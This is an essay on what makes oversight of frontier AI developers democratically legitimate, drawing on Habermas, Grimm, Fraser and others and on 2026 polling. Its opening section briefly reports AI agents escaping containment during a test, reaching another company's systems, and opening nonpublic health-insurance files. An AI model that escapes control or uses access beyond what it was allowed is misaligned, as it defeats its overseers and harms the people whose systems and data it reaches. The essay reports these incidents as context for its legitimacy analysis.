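# Democratic Legitimacy of Oversight Bodies for Frontier AI Developers without a Shared Public Sphere

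## Who oversees frontier AI developers and what makes oversight legitimate

Frontier AI developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. An oversight body is any public, private or mixed organization that sets rules for these companies, inspects them or can stop them. Calls for stronger oversight multiplied in 2026 after a series of incidents with AI agents, models that carry out tasks by operating software on their own. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* recounts how OpenAI's agents escaped containment during a test in July and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Another OpenAI agent opened nonpublic files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

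Suppose a regulator responds to such an incident by ordering a developer to halt a training run, the long computation in which a new model learns from data. The developer loses money, its customers wait, a rival abroad may catch up, and people who fear the model feel safer. Any of them can ask what right the regulator had to decide, and the regulator needs more than technical competence to answer them.

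A company that stops itself faces a milder version of the question because it uses only the control it already has over its own computers. OpenAI did this in September 2026 when it paused training of its most advanced models (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*). The question is harder when the order comes from outside, as it did in a real case close to the imagined one. In June 2026, a US government directive required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after concern about a reported way around their safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days. Biometric Update notes that the episode raised questions about the evidence behind the restriction and how anyone could have it reviewed.

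### The kinds of oversight body

The oversight body closest to a model's training is inside the company that develops it. In May 2024, OpenAI's board created a Safety and Security Committee led by four directors, including chief executive Sam Altman (OpenAI, 2024). At first the committee could only make recommendations to the full board. By September 2024, it had a new chair, the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter, and the authority to delay launches until the company had addressed safety concerns (Fortune, 2024).

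Public officials strengthened the arrangement in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware secured 20 concessions before agreeing not to object. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) reports that the nonprofit that controls the company gained approval rights over safety decisions, including the power to halt a model's release, but still judges the outcome contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) adds that within a year at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the committee's chair, must not sit on the company's board. The committee can therefore compel the company, but the public does not choose its members. The California Attorney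 General (2025), who holds elected office, did sign the agreement “on behalf of the People of the State of California”.

Industry standards bodies write technical rules for many companies at once. In the European Union, the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC draft standards that companies can use to show they comply with the AI Act. *Democratic Deficits in Global AI Governance* describes many such organisations as dominated by corporate representatives and industry experts, with participation fees that are often prohibitive for others. Companies and national standards bodies supply the people who draft the standards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reportedly plan their own body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (Stan 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). Standards are binding only when a law, a contract or a regulator penalises companies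 for ignoring them.

Australia's plans show the difference between a government testing institute and a statutory regulator, whose powers come from an act of parliament. In November 2026 the government announced that it would legislate safety duties for frontier AI companies, as the law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) explains. The Australian AI Safety Institute, which the government set up, is to provide technical expertise and can tell the government that a model is dangerous. A new regulator, which the government plans to create under a law that parliament must pass, is to enforce the duties on companies with “significant penalties”. The announcement came without draft legislation, so it is not yet clear whether the regulator will have the power to halt a training run.

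Parliamentary committees are the bodies closest to voters. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, which has reported on the governance of AI in the United Kingdom, consists of MPs chosen by other MPs. The Westminster Foundation for Democracy (WFD), which supports parliaments around the world, says such committees can summon industry leaders, request records on security problems, hold public hearings and check whether regulators have enough money. The committee can press a company for answers but cannot order it to stop a training run. Among the bodies discussed so far, those with the power to stop a model are further from voters.

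International forums have the widest membership but the least power to compel companies. Governments send the delegates to the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which meets in May 2027 and cannot bind a company. Declarations that companies sign themselves are no stronger. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, backed a “Paris call” in which the companies promise to allow some independent testing and to shut systems down when things go wrong. The United States and China did not sign, and it is unclear how anyone would enforce the promises.

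Some arrangements divide oversight between government and the companies. Under the voluntary accord that six technology companies signed with the White House in September 2026, the companies themselves hire the external auditor who monitors the safety of their models, with a deadline of 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The government convened the signatories and follows up on the dates.

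### What legitimacy means

Political theorists use "legitimacy" in two senses that are easy to confuse. Normative legitimacy is the right to make decisions that bind others. Sociological legitimacy exists when the people subject to a power believe that its holder exercises it rightly. The regulator in the example might have a sound legal and moral claim to halt the training run while the public regards it as a tool of the developer's competitors. It might also be widely trusted while acting far beyond its mandate.

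*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) links sociological legitimacy to three impressions: that a decision has reasons behind it, that it has an identifiable author, and that someone is accountable for it. People who learn of the halt order would want to see the risk assessment, know which agency signed the order, and know where the developer can appeal. The same paper finds that private companies have “power without recognized authorship”, because they set norms for speech and access on a huge scale outside the channels that the public recognises as conferring authority.

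Experiments offer some evidence of what shapes these beliefs. *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization* (Wielinga and Buijsman, 2024) reviews studies going back to the 1970s in which people were more satisfied with a result when they saw the process as fair, whether or not the result favoured them. People cared about "voice", the chance to be heard, and "benevolence", a clear willingness of the decision makers to consider their needs. The paper also describes a 2019 experiment by Lee and colleagues in which an algorithm divided goods among the members of a group. Explaining the algorithm's rules did not make participants think it fairer, but letting them discuss and change the division did, even though 80 per cent of the groups changed nothing. Wielinga and Buijsman allow that participants may have valued the say itself, or may have found by trying alternatives that the original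 division was already the best. The experiment involved small groups sharing out goods, not a state agency facing a large company. Still, if people think better of a decision because they had a power to change it that they hardly used, an oversight body could get people to believe in its legitimacy by handing out such powers, though that belief would not give it the right to decide.

A second division, independent of the first, is between sources of legitimacy. The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf, writing about the European Union, separated input legitimacy, which comes from the people's say in a decision, from output legitimacy, which comes from good results. Vivien Schmidt, who also studies the Union, later added throughput legitimacy, which comes from an open, competent, fair and corruption-free procedure for turning input into results.

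All three kinds of legitimacy apply to the halt order. It has input legitimacy if voters elected the parliament that gave the regulator its power. It has throughput legitimacy if the regulator followed published criteria, heard the developer and gave reasons. It has output legitimacy if the halt prevented harm, but this is hard to show because an unfinished model leaves no record of the damage it would have done. A central bank can cite the inflation rate, but a regulator that stops a training run can cite mostly forecasts, so it has to rely more on input and throughput legitimacy. Schmidt argues that procedure can help only so much. In her view, good results and a strong popular say can each partly make up for weakness in the other, but good procedure cannot make up for weakness in either, and corrupt or incompetent procedure undermines both.

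Three more terms describe how a right to decide passes from people to a body and stays under their control. Authorisation is the act by which people give a body the right to decide for them. In the example, that right passes from voters to parliament, and then through a statute to the regulator. Accountability is a body's duty to explain itself to a forum that can judge it and impose consequences, as when a committee questions the regulator's head and parliament can cut the regulator's budget or rewrite its powers. Contestation means challenging a decision before someone able to change it, such as a court that can lift the halt. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, regard the ability to contest decisions collectively as a guard against error, exclusion and arbitrary rule. They suggest that strengthening it would considerably help attempts to bring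 the public into AI governance. The directive to Anthropic shows why contestation matters, because the government's authority to issue an order does not itself provide a way to test the evidence for it.

### Whether private AI development needs democratic authorisation

So far, only the regulator has had to justify its role. A more basic dispute is over what right a private company has to train such a model at all.

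In *AGI and Democracy*, the philosopher Seth Lazar and the former White House adviser Alex Pascal (2023) argue that companies have no right by default to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to perform any cognitive task at least as well as the median human. They reason that in a democracy the people are sovereign and govern together as equals, at least through representatives. AGI could reshape economies, politics and culture more than any earlier invention, yet a few people at very few companies are now choosing for everybody whether to build it. Lazar and Pascal conclude that pursuing AGI requires an explicit public decision in favour. They consider guardrails insufficient because rules on how to build AGI safely presuppose that somebody will build it, and they cite human cloning as evidence that societies can decline a technology.

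Lazar and Pascal also anticipate the objection that the companies have public-spirited boards and already consult the public. They reply that a board cannot represent the societies that AGI would change. Consultation produces public input, meaning views collected by a body that keeps the final decision, controls the agenda and decides where input is welcome. When investors have put tens of billions of dollars into a company, Lazar and Pascal expect financial interests to determine that agenda whatever the corporate structure. Altman himself told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that if AI is to be democratic, the most important decisions cannot rest with “labs in San Francisco alone”.

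If Lazar and Pascal are right, the halt order needs much less justification, because the developer should have had permission before the training run began. Their argument has two weaknesses. It depends on AGI being exceptional, since liberal societies do not normally put inventions to a vote, and a given training run may not be a step towards AGI. The essay also does not settle what would count as the public's decision. It could be a statute, a referendum or a legislature's long silence after open debate, and these would give different answers.

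In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich (2022) rejects the proposal that more people should take part in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment. He argues that the proposal answers no real demand for legitimation and duplicates existing governance structures. He also argues that it uses up resources in a way that leads to injustice, creates its own moral blind spots, and is the wrong response to the injustices that motivate it. He would rather improve the democratic quality of administration and the executive. In the example, that means a well-run agency under proper democratic control, which would not need to hold a mass consultation before each order.

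Some defenders of participation answer sceptics by pointing to its benefits. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) argues that democratic processes cost companies less than reacting to regulation, antitrust action or a collapse in public trust. Wielinga and Buijsman point out that an argument from benefits fails if some other arrangement produces better results. They instead draw on the political theorist Iris Marion Young, for whom justice includes taking part in determining the conditions of one's own action. They argue that a developer who shapes people's lives without listening to them dominates them, even if the product is good.

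That reply answers Himmelreich's first objection, because it names a demand that participation meets. It is less effective against the charge of duplication, since an ordinary agency could also listen. On duplication, an essay from Publix, a Berlin centre for journalism, argues that companies like to call themselves aligned with democratic values because they operate in democratic countries, while they keep the real decisions about AI to themselves. Existing structures make new ones redundant only if they reach those decisions. *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* (Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues against eight common sceptical arguments, though it concedes that democratisation may have real drawbacks. Much of the disagreement with Himmelreich is about means, since he says himself that he asks how to democratise AI more than whether to.

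Andy Masley, a blogger, worries instead about majorities. In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, he imagines a town that is 80 per cent Catholic and 10 per cent Muslim and votes on everything anyone wants to build, so a mosque never gets permission. He calls this homogenising democracy and contrasts it with pluralist democracy, in which people with very different values have a say over how they are governed but cannot impose one way of life on each other. If a quarter of the population likes a product and half hates it, he argues, the half that hates it has no right to abolish it. He would not put the values of chatbots to a vote either. Polls find that more Americans view Jefferson Davis, the president of the Confederacy, favourably than unfavourably, and Masley is glad that the leading models do not reflect that opinion.

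This is a strong argument against majority control of private products, but Masley himself limits its reach. He accepts that AI could concentrate power in the companies and impose risks, including existential ones, that citizens never agreed to. He compares these risks to a neighbour's access to nuclear weapons, over which he thinks people should have democratic control. *Democratising AI* (Seger et al., 2023) distinguishes the democratisation of AI's use, development, profits and governance, where governance means weighing access against society's other needs and values. Masley objects to majorities policing use and dictating what models say, but halting a training run because it endangers outsiders is an act of governance, and his concession about imposed risks covers it.

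Masley still disagrees with Lazar and Pascal about whether a particular training run is more like the mosque or the weapon. Experts can estimate the probability of harm, but they cannot determine how much risk other people should have to bear, so the dispute over authorisation comes back to who decides that.

### Whose authorisation

In democratic theory, oversight gets its legitimacy from the demos, the group of people entitled to rule themselves together. For most laws the demos is the citizens of a state, and few people question this. Frontier AI makes the demos harder to define, because an American regulator could trace its authority to halt a model to American voters, yet the model would have users, and possibly victims, almost everywhere. Parliamentarians for Global Action, an international network of legislators, complains that states without major AI companies are building AI into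 public services and critical infrastructure with no say over how anyone develops or releases it. If the demos includes everyone affected, no existing election lets all of its members vote.

Authorisation also requires more than a vote. People who give a body the right to decide need some idea of what it will decide about, some chance to hear the case against, and a way to notice afterwards if it has decided badly. Theorists in the tradition of the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas look for these things in the public sphere, the open network of debate in which people form opinions on common matters and hold those in power to account. In a country with such a debate, the regulator can publish its reasons for halting the run, the developer can dispute them, newspapers and opposition politicians can take sides, and voters can draw their conclusions at the next election. Each link in the chain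 of authorisation relies on that exchange. If the people affected by frontier AI do not share a public sphere, a regulator backed by a statute and a parliament may still be unable to explain its decision to most of those who live with it. Can elections and parliaments make oversight legitimate under those conditions, or does legitimacy require new institutions or organised public input to supply what is missing?

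## Why legitimate oversight may need public debate

Deliberative democracy is a school of political theory that traces the legitimacy of a decision to the public reasoning behind it as well as to the vote that settles it. Its ideas support an argument that elections cannot by themselves make the oversight of frontier AI developers legitimate:

1. A binding decision is legitimate only if the people it binds can see it as the result of their own opinion-forming.
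2. Votes achieve this only when a common debate comes before them and continues after them.
3. No such debate exists on frontier AI.
4. An elected overseer therefore cannot legitimise its rule by election alone.

The first two steps draw on Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026), who wrote about the public sphere throughout his career. Step 1 allows for disagreement. A developer that receives a halt order may think it foolish, and so may voters who backed the losing party, but they can still regard it as the product of a process in which they argued, lost and may yet win. Under Step 1, however, good results alone do not make a decision legitimate. Habermas (2022) notes in *Reflections and Hypotheses on a Further Structural Transformation* that state services can match citizens' interests without carrying out a will that the citizens formed democratically. On this view, a regulator that stopped a dangerous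 training run without any public discussion would have helped people without having the right to decide for them.

Step 3 is a factual claim that evidence on news coverage and public knowledge can support or undermine. If steps 1 to 3 are true, step 4 follows. This conclusion is fairly modest. An elected body could still become legitimate if something else supplied the missing debate, and the argument gives no reason to think unelected bodies would do better. Most of the theoretical dispute is over step 2.

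### From public debate to a halt order

In *Between Facts and Norms*, published in German in 1992, Habermas explained how debate gives votes their authority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* traces the outline of this model to his first book, from 1962. The theory starts from the problem that a modern state has only its own lawful procedures to justify its power, whereas subjects once obeyed a king because they believed God had appointed him. It is not obvious why the people who lose should accept an outcome because it followed a procedure.

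Habermas's 2022 restatement of his view holds that democratic procedure combines two conditions: everyone whom a decision may affect takes part as an equal, and the decision depends on prior discussion of the relevant information, proposals and objections. Both are needed because a procedure without discussion would only count opinions that nobody had to defend, and one that excluded some of the people affected would leave them ruled by others, however well reasoned the decisions were.

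Millions of people cannot deliberate in one room, so Habermas's theory divides the work between an informal and a formal track. Flynn explains how the two fit together in *Communicative Power in Habermas's Theory of Democracy*. The informal track consists of conversations, associations, campaigns and the press. Its participants have no deadline for reaching a decision, so they can take time to work out what a problem is and describe it in their own words. Habermas compares this track to a warning system with sensors throughout society. A nurse who sees an AI system misread scans, or a translator who no longer gets work, may notice something that no ministry measures. Associations turn such complaints into public issues, and journalists sort the claims and counterclaims. This gives people influence, but not yet the power to make binding decisions.

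Parliaments and courts make up the formal track, with rules for weighing reasons and the authority to decide. Elections connect the formal track to the informal one by determining who sits in parliament. When members take up an issue, debate it and pass a statute, public influence becomes what Habermas calls communicative power, an idea he adapts from the political theorist Hannah Arendt. Communicative power is the power of a common will that people form by talking without coercion.

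The statute then directs the administration. Regulators and civil servants work by a logic of efficiency and command, and the law translates the outcome of the debate into terms they can apply. Law is also supposed to protect the administration from social power, the ability of privileged interests to get their way regardless of the arguments. A frontier AI developer has this power through its money and its control of information about its own models.

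In the case of the halt order, researchers and campaigners would first argue in public about dangerous training runs. Parties would take positions and voters would choose among them. Parliament would pass a statute setting a level of risk above which a regulator may halt a run, and the regulator would apply it to a particular model. People would then debate and judge the results, and vote accordingly at the next election. Without the earlier debate, members of parliament would have won their seats on issues such as taxes and hospitals, and whoever lobbied them hardest might determine the level of risk. Voters would also need the later debate to form a considered view of the halt before they vote.

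Habermas does not expect public debate to end in consensus. He thinks that people who care about being right argue harder, and that democracy benefits when they contradict each other. They must already share only a commitment to the constitutional principles that give a minority reason to accept a majority's decision for the time being. This creates a problem for overseeing frontier AI that better news coverage would not solve. A Kenyan and an American may read the same article about a model and disagree productively about it, but they share no constitution that requires either to accept being outvoted.

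Flynn finds that the theory is ambiguous about how communicative power arises, which matters for new oversight bodies. In some passages it arises wherever citizens reach shared convictions through argument, but in others only when an elected assembly turns public influence into a formal decision. On the broader reading, a regulator could draw some legitimacy from a lively public debate by responding to it directly. On the narrower reading, the debate would give the regulator no legitimacy until parliament legislated, and a developer's own consultation could never replace a statute.

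The theory is also vague about how much debate is enough. Few people discuss fishing quotas or aircraft certification, yet hardly anyone thinks those rules illegitimate. Habermas concedes that turnout and public knowledge were far from satisfactory long before digital media. He asks only that citizens can see, from time to time, a recognisable connection between how they voted and what the government did. A defender of step 2 can reply that aircraft rules apply a settled view of acceptable risk, whereas there is no settled view of how much risk from frontier AI people should have to bear. If so, the need for debate depends on how new and contested a question is, and step 2 applies more strongly to the first law on halting training runs than to routine orders made under it.

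### The fragmented digital public sphere

Journalists have a large role in the theory because they select and check what reaches the whole public. In his 2022 essay, Habermas argues that digital platforms have weakened this role without replacing it. Platforms let every reader become an author, which at first seemed likely to give all citizens a public voice. But platforms do not take editorial responsibility for what users publish, and users form groups around particular topics or people and shut out dissent.

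He worries most that members of such groups stop regarding the general public sphere as a place that includes all citizens and treat it as one more rival camp. If a regulator then published careful reasons for a halt order, many people might read them as propaganda from the other side.

Habermas's evidence is stronger on media habits than on these attitudes. A long-running German study found that the reach of printed newspapers and magazines fell from 60 per cent in 2005 to 22 per cent in 2020, and from 40 to 6 per cent among people aged 14 to 29. But in a European Union survey from late 2019, 77 per cent of respondents named television as a main source of national political news, and only 20 per cent named social media. Habermas infers that television and radio still gave at least three-quarters of the Union's electorate reliable and varied political information. He acknowledges that there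 are no data to test his hypothesis about changed perceptions. The figures do not establish whether common debate has declined along with print. They also predate the spread of chatbots, which give each user a separate answer.

Even an intact national public sphere would include only some of the people frontier AI affects. Habermas observes that public debate is directed towards a centre with the power to act, and that this still confines it to national territories. People in different countries can discuss the same model online, but they have no common government to address.

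### Grimm and Habermas on a European parliament

Europeans have argued for decades about whether a parliament can be established before a shared public exists. Dieter Grimm, a German constitutional lawyer and former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, made the sceptical case in 1995. *The Emergence of a European Community of Communication* reports that he saw a public sphere as a precondition for a viable European democracy. In his view, a parliament depends on parties, associations and media to convey public opinion to it and explain its decisions to the public. Europe had these mostly within its member states and in many languages, so he thought that giving the European Parliament more power would move decisions away from functioning national publics to a European public that did not yet exist. *The Integrative Function of a European Constitution* places him among the leading German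 scholars who hold that there can be no constitution without a state and a people.

Grimm later called for European parties, trade unions and media, so that competing interests could be expressed and balanced before an election, according to a report of his *Keynote Lecture von Prof. Dieter Grimm* (2017). He also wanted clearer limits on what the Union decides, and he would have reduced its treaties to constitutional essentials, returning the other provisions to ordinary politics. Hertie School's *Dieter Grimm and the way forward for the European project* adds that he wanted voters to see a more direct link between national parties and the groups in the European Parliament. Grimm's proposals imply that people could build the missing public, and that much of the work would happen outside parliament.

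Habermas accepted that European democracy needs a public sphere but denied that the public sphere must come first. *Habermas and the Preservation of European Modernity* summarises his argument that the solidarity citizens of a nation-state feel towards strangers developed through a slow historical process, which need not stop at national borders. He also argued that Europe does not need a single newspaper or television channel, because national media could cover European issues more steadily and report how people in other member states see them.

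On this view, common institutions help produce the debate they need, because people start arguing across borders when a body with real power makes decisions that matter to all of them. In *Why Europe Needs a Constitution* (2001), Habermas complained that European directives affected, on one estimate, up to 70 per cent of the regulations of national agencies, yet the directives had no serious exposure to public opinion. He thought authority passed on by national governments was enough for treaties between states, but not for a large network of committees making decisions above them.

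The evidence since then gives Habermas limited support. *Habermas, Supranational Democracy and the European Constitution* objects that legal integration has not brought social integration, and notes that several member states rejected the proposed constitution. The German legal scholar Claudio Franzius (2004) judges in *Europäische Öffentlichkeit?* that hoping to create a common civic outlook through legal institutions asks a great deal of a European constitution. Calhoun, in *The Democratic integration of Europe*, blames political and economic elites for failing to foster a European public sphere. If he is right, that sphere may be weak more because of neglect than because of any fixed limit, but this also suggests that those who run common institutions will not create a public unless they have a reason to.

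Under Grimm's position, the power to halt a frontier AI training run would stay with national regulators, which answer to publics that already exist, and governments could coordinate by treaty. On this view, an elected world assembly for AI would be premature. But most countries have no frontier developer within reach of their laws, so their regulators would be accountable to the public but have little control over frontier AI.

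Habermas's position would favour an international overseer with visible powers, provided that national parliaments and media debated its decisions at the same time. But such a body would have to make decisions in the years before its public formed, with authority it had not yet earned. An AI overseer might face its hardest decision in its first year, whereas the European Union has had decades to develop a public.

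### Fraser's two tests for debate across borders

In 2007, the American philosopher Nancy Fraser asked what a public sphere that crossed borders would have to look like. She argued that earlier theories, including Habermas's, had assumed without saying so a national setting in which fellow citizens debated in a national language and addressed a state that could act on what they said. Without that setting, the fact that people in many countries are discussing the same thing shows little about whether their discussion serves a democratic function. She proposed two tests for this.

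One condition is inclusion, meaning that everyone a decision affects should be able to join the debate as a peer. The other is efficacy, meaning that the resulting opinion must be able to influence a decision-maker. For Fraser, efficacy requires both a mechanism that turns opinion into binding law and an authority under that law that is capable of dealing with the problem.

Existing debates about AI tend to do well on only one of the two tests. A debate in the US Congress addresses an authority that can act against the largest American developers, but it excludes most of the people who use their models. The US directive against Anthropic's models took effect at once, even though the foreign users it targeted had no vote in the United States. The United Nations' dialogue on AI includes far more countries but has no power to act against these developers. Almost anyone with an internet connection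 and the right language can join arguments on social media, but those arguments aren't addressed to anyone in particular.

To pass both of Fraser's tests, an overseer would need authority over developers wherever they train their models, and a forum in which affected people of any nationality could take part on equal terms. No existing body comes close. The tests do not establish how much strength on one could make up for weakness on the other.

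They also depend on who counts as affected, which for a powerful model might be nearly everyone. Fraser later preferred to include everyone subject to the same governance structure. This test is easier to apply, but it can leave out the people with the most to lose. For example, a foreign user who loses access because of an American order is plausibly subject to American governance, but someone who loses a job to an unregulated American model may not be.

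### Removable rulers

Minimalist theories of democracy reject step 1, and step 2 then loses its purpose. The economist Joseph Schumpeter argued in 1942 that there is no popular will for governments to carry out. He thought people reason worse about politics than about their own affairs, and that politicians manufacture much of what passes for public opinion. He therefore defined democracy as an arrangement in which individuals gain the power to decide by competing for votes. The voters' job is to produce a government and, when they choose, replace it.

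The political scientist Adam Przeworski gave this view a better defence in 1999. He accepted that elections may not produce rational, representative or fair government, but valued them because they let people with opposed interests change rulers without bloodshed. A losing party has reason to give up office peacefully if it expects a fair chance of winning later, and the vote shows everyone roughly how many people would be on each side of a fight.

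A minimalist would require little of an AI overseer beyond a link to someone voters can remove. The regulator in the example could halt a training run if it acted under a valid statute and the minister responsible belonged to a government that might lose the next election. Citizens would not need to have discussed compute thresholds, which are limits on how much calculation is used to train a model. This view avoids a problem in step 2, since strictly requiring informed debate would make most of what elected governments do illegitimate.

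But the power to remove a government is useful only to people who know what it did. Voters who have never heard of the halt order cannot hold it against anyone, so minimalism needs at least enough public information to connect decisions with the people who made them. In another work from 1999, Przeworski, Bernard Manin and Susan Stokes explain that elections control governments weakly because voters have only one vote to judge a whole record and know less than the government about how that record came about. AI policy would be a small part of that record.

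The theory also applies poorly to people outside the electorate. Foreign users cannot vote out an American president, and Przeworski's argument about domestic peace gives them no reason to accept the president's decisions. The theory also relies on electoral losers getting another chance to win. If a regulator wrongly let a developer finish a model that went on to cause irreversible harm, a change of government would come too late.

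### Many publics and competing discourses

Other critics agree that legitimacy needs debate but deny that it must be a single debate. The American philosopher James Bohman argued in 2007 that democracy across borders should work with several peoples, or *demoi*, instead of waiting for them to merge into one. His minimum standard is that people can begin deliberation, which means they can put an issue on the agenda, including the question of who makes the rules, and get a response. Anyone without this power is dominated, because others can change that person's obligations at will.

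An overseer on Bohman's model would need to let many different groups raise issues. Patients worried about a medical AI model, workers who label training data, and a government whose systems an AI agent had broken into could each require the overseer to examine an issue, and each would hear how the others saw it. This suits an international problem better than a single debate in one language. The model is weakest when the overseer has to decide. It must either issue a halt order or not, and a right to start a discussion does not determine whose view prevails when the publics disagree. Groups with lawyers and staff would also start more discussions than groups without them.

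The political theorist John Dryzek focuses on discourses, or shared ways of making sense of an issue, rather than on groups of people. Some people understand frontier AI as a possible catastrophe, others as a race between powers, and others as a matter of jobs and discrimination. In Dryzek's account, a decision gains legitimacy when it responds to the balance of competing discourses in the public sphere, as long as many competent people shape that balance and no government or company engineers it. Discourses cross borders easily, so this standard can be applied without first defining who belongs to the demos. In 2008, Dryzek and Simon Niemeyer proposed that a “chamber of discourses” could represent these discourses directly.

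Dryzek's overseer would have to show that it had considered every significant discourse and explain why it gave some more weight than others. An unelected person would still have to decide which discourses are significant and how much weight each gets, and would hold great power as a result. Citizens could not remove a discourse from office as they can a representative who misjudges them. Developers could also pay for research and advertising that made their preferred way of seeing AI look more widespread than it was.

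Bohman and Dryzek thus keep most of step 2 but remove the word "common". Habermas partly agrees with them, since he too expects rival opinions and would connect Europe's national publics without replacing them. But under their version, step 3 needs more than proof that people in different countries discuss AI separately. A critic would have to show that these debates fail to influence one another or never reach an overseer. Separate elections in each country would not fix either problem.

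### Organised publics

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han think that much writing on AI and democracy wrongly pictures citizens as individuals who set their interests aside and reason together. They argue that people actually form their political views in families, congregations, unions, parties and movements, and enter politics to win something for a group or a cause. Farrell's companion essay, *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, describes democracy as a struggle over power and resources, in which the great hope is to moderate the struggle enough to bring civil peace, greater fairness and some good policies.

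Farrell and Han take their idea of a public from the American philosopher John Dewey. A public forms when people recognise that other people's actions affect them and organise to respond. It lasts because its members keep meeting, bargaining and revising what they want. One of their examples is ISAIAH, a Minnesota coalition that includes Muslim centres, churches, rural organisers and about 500 child-care centres. When the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, the coalition's progressive Christians were furious, while many of its other members approved. The coalition held together because its leaders had spent years negotiating with one another, and in 2023 it helped to pass a large package of social legislation through a state senate with a one-seat majority.

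Farrell and Han take another example, closer to AI oversight, from David Robinson's book *Voices in the Code*, which describes the algorithm that allocates donated kidneys to patients across the United States. Doctors and scientists dominated the early argument, then had to share it with patients and donors' families who understood fairness differently. They took a decade to reach a compromise most of them could accept. The debate gave people with a direct stake some control over a technical rule that could determine who lived, even though it never involved the whole nation.

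This account also explains what is missing when a company recruits a representative sample of people to discuss its models. Farrell's essay cites the political theorist Hanna Pitkin, who compared one kind of representation to a map because a group that resembles the population gives information about it. But the population has not authorised the group to act, and the group does not report back. Farrell applies this to OpenAI's 2023 call for experiments in democratic input, whose results would not bind the company. Such a group may disband before anyone outside learns what it concluded. The philosopher Cristina Lafont raises a related objection to assemblies chosen by lot. By contrast, a party or union lasts from year to year, and its members can replace its leaders.

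On Farrell and Han's view, an AI overseer would have to deal with lasting organisations that can bargain and apply pressure. Unions, patients' groups, consumer associations and safety campaigners might negotiate the criteria for halting a training run, obtain the evidence behind each order to halt, and campaign against the government if the overseer ignored the agreement. Elections would matter because these groups could deliver or withhold votes.

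The weakness of relying on organised groups is that the people most affected by a technology may be the least organised. Users in a dozen countries who rely on the same model have no reason to know one another, while the developers have money, staff and regular access to ministers. Farrell and Han acknowledge that organised publics can also turn against democracy, as civic associations did in Germany before the Nazis took power. The kidney debate had a settled medical community and ten years to reach agreement, whereas AI developers replace their leading models within months. Any agreement among organised groups would also not bind anyone else until a parliament or regulator adopted it, and people outside the groups could still question who had represented them.

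## Whether a shared public debate about frontier AI exists

In research on European media, the sociologists Klaus Eder and Cathleen Kantner proposed in 2000 that people share a debate when they discuss the same issues, at the same time, under the same criteria of relevance. The last condition means that they agree on what kinds of consideration bear on the issue. Suppose one person thinks that halting a training run would eliminate too many jobs and another thinks it would prevent a disaster. They share a debate only if each accepts that the other's concern matters to the decision.

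Whether a shared debate exists depends a good deal on what researchers measure. The German sociologist Jürgen Gerhards tracked how German quality newspapers covered European issues from 1951 to 1995 and concluded that Europe mattered very little in German public debate. In the same volume, Eder and Kantner looked at particular issues, such as citizenship, and saw a European public sphere emerging. Studies of frontier AI could split the same way, since a newspaper may write little about it in most weeks and a great deal after an incident.

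According to *The Emergence of a European Community of Communication*, a debate that crosses borders also requires speakers and listeners to recognise each other as legitimate participants and treat the issue as a common problem. People can follow a foreign argument closely and still dismiss the people making it because they are foreign.

### The debate within the United States

A common debate is easiest to find in the United States, because it has a national press, a national government and several of the leading developers. Americans were certainly discussing AI at the same time in the autumn of 2026, but it is less clear that they were discussing the same issue, because "AI" can mean a chatbot, a data centre or a training run.

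Much of the public argument about AI has been about data centres. In a New York Times and Siena University poll of 1,503 likely voters in early September 2026, 61 per cent opposed building data centres for AI and 34 per cent supported it. According to TechRadar's *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US* (2026), 32 per cent named water or the environment as their biggest worry, 21 per cent named local communities and resources, and only 10 per cent named the regulation of AI. A dispute about water gives an oversight body little guidance on when to halt a training run.

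The data centre dispute shows that an argument about AI can spread well beyond the people who live near data centres. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) reports a poll by the consultancy Milltown Partners in which 49 per cent supported a temporary ban on new construction and 16 per cent opposed one. Only 8 per cent of the people who opposed data centres knew of one near their home. The rest presumably formed their opinion from the news or from other people.

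American voters agree more about which AI issues matter than their parties' disputes suggest. In a September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Most Democrats and most Republicans agreed on both (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). Republicans cared more than Democrats about economic growth and competition with China, and less about the environment. In an October poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, majorities in both parties saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, but 66 per cent of Democrats and only 36 per cent of Republicans saw a high risk of greater economic inequality (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad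 for society, oppose more data centers*).

These gaps don't prove that the parties apply different criteria of relevance. A Republican who thinks AI is unlikely to increase inequality may still accept that inequality would count against AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that people's views did not closely follow age or party. Those who expected AI to take jobs were more pessimistic about it in other respects too. On control and jobs, then, the country probably meets all three of Eder and Kantner's conditions.

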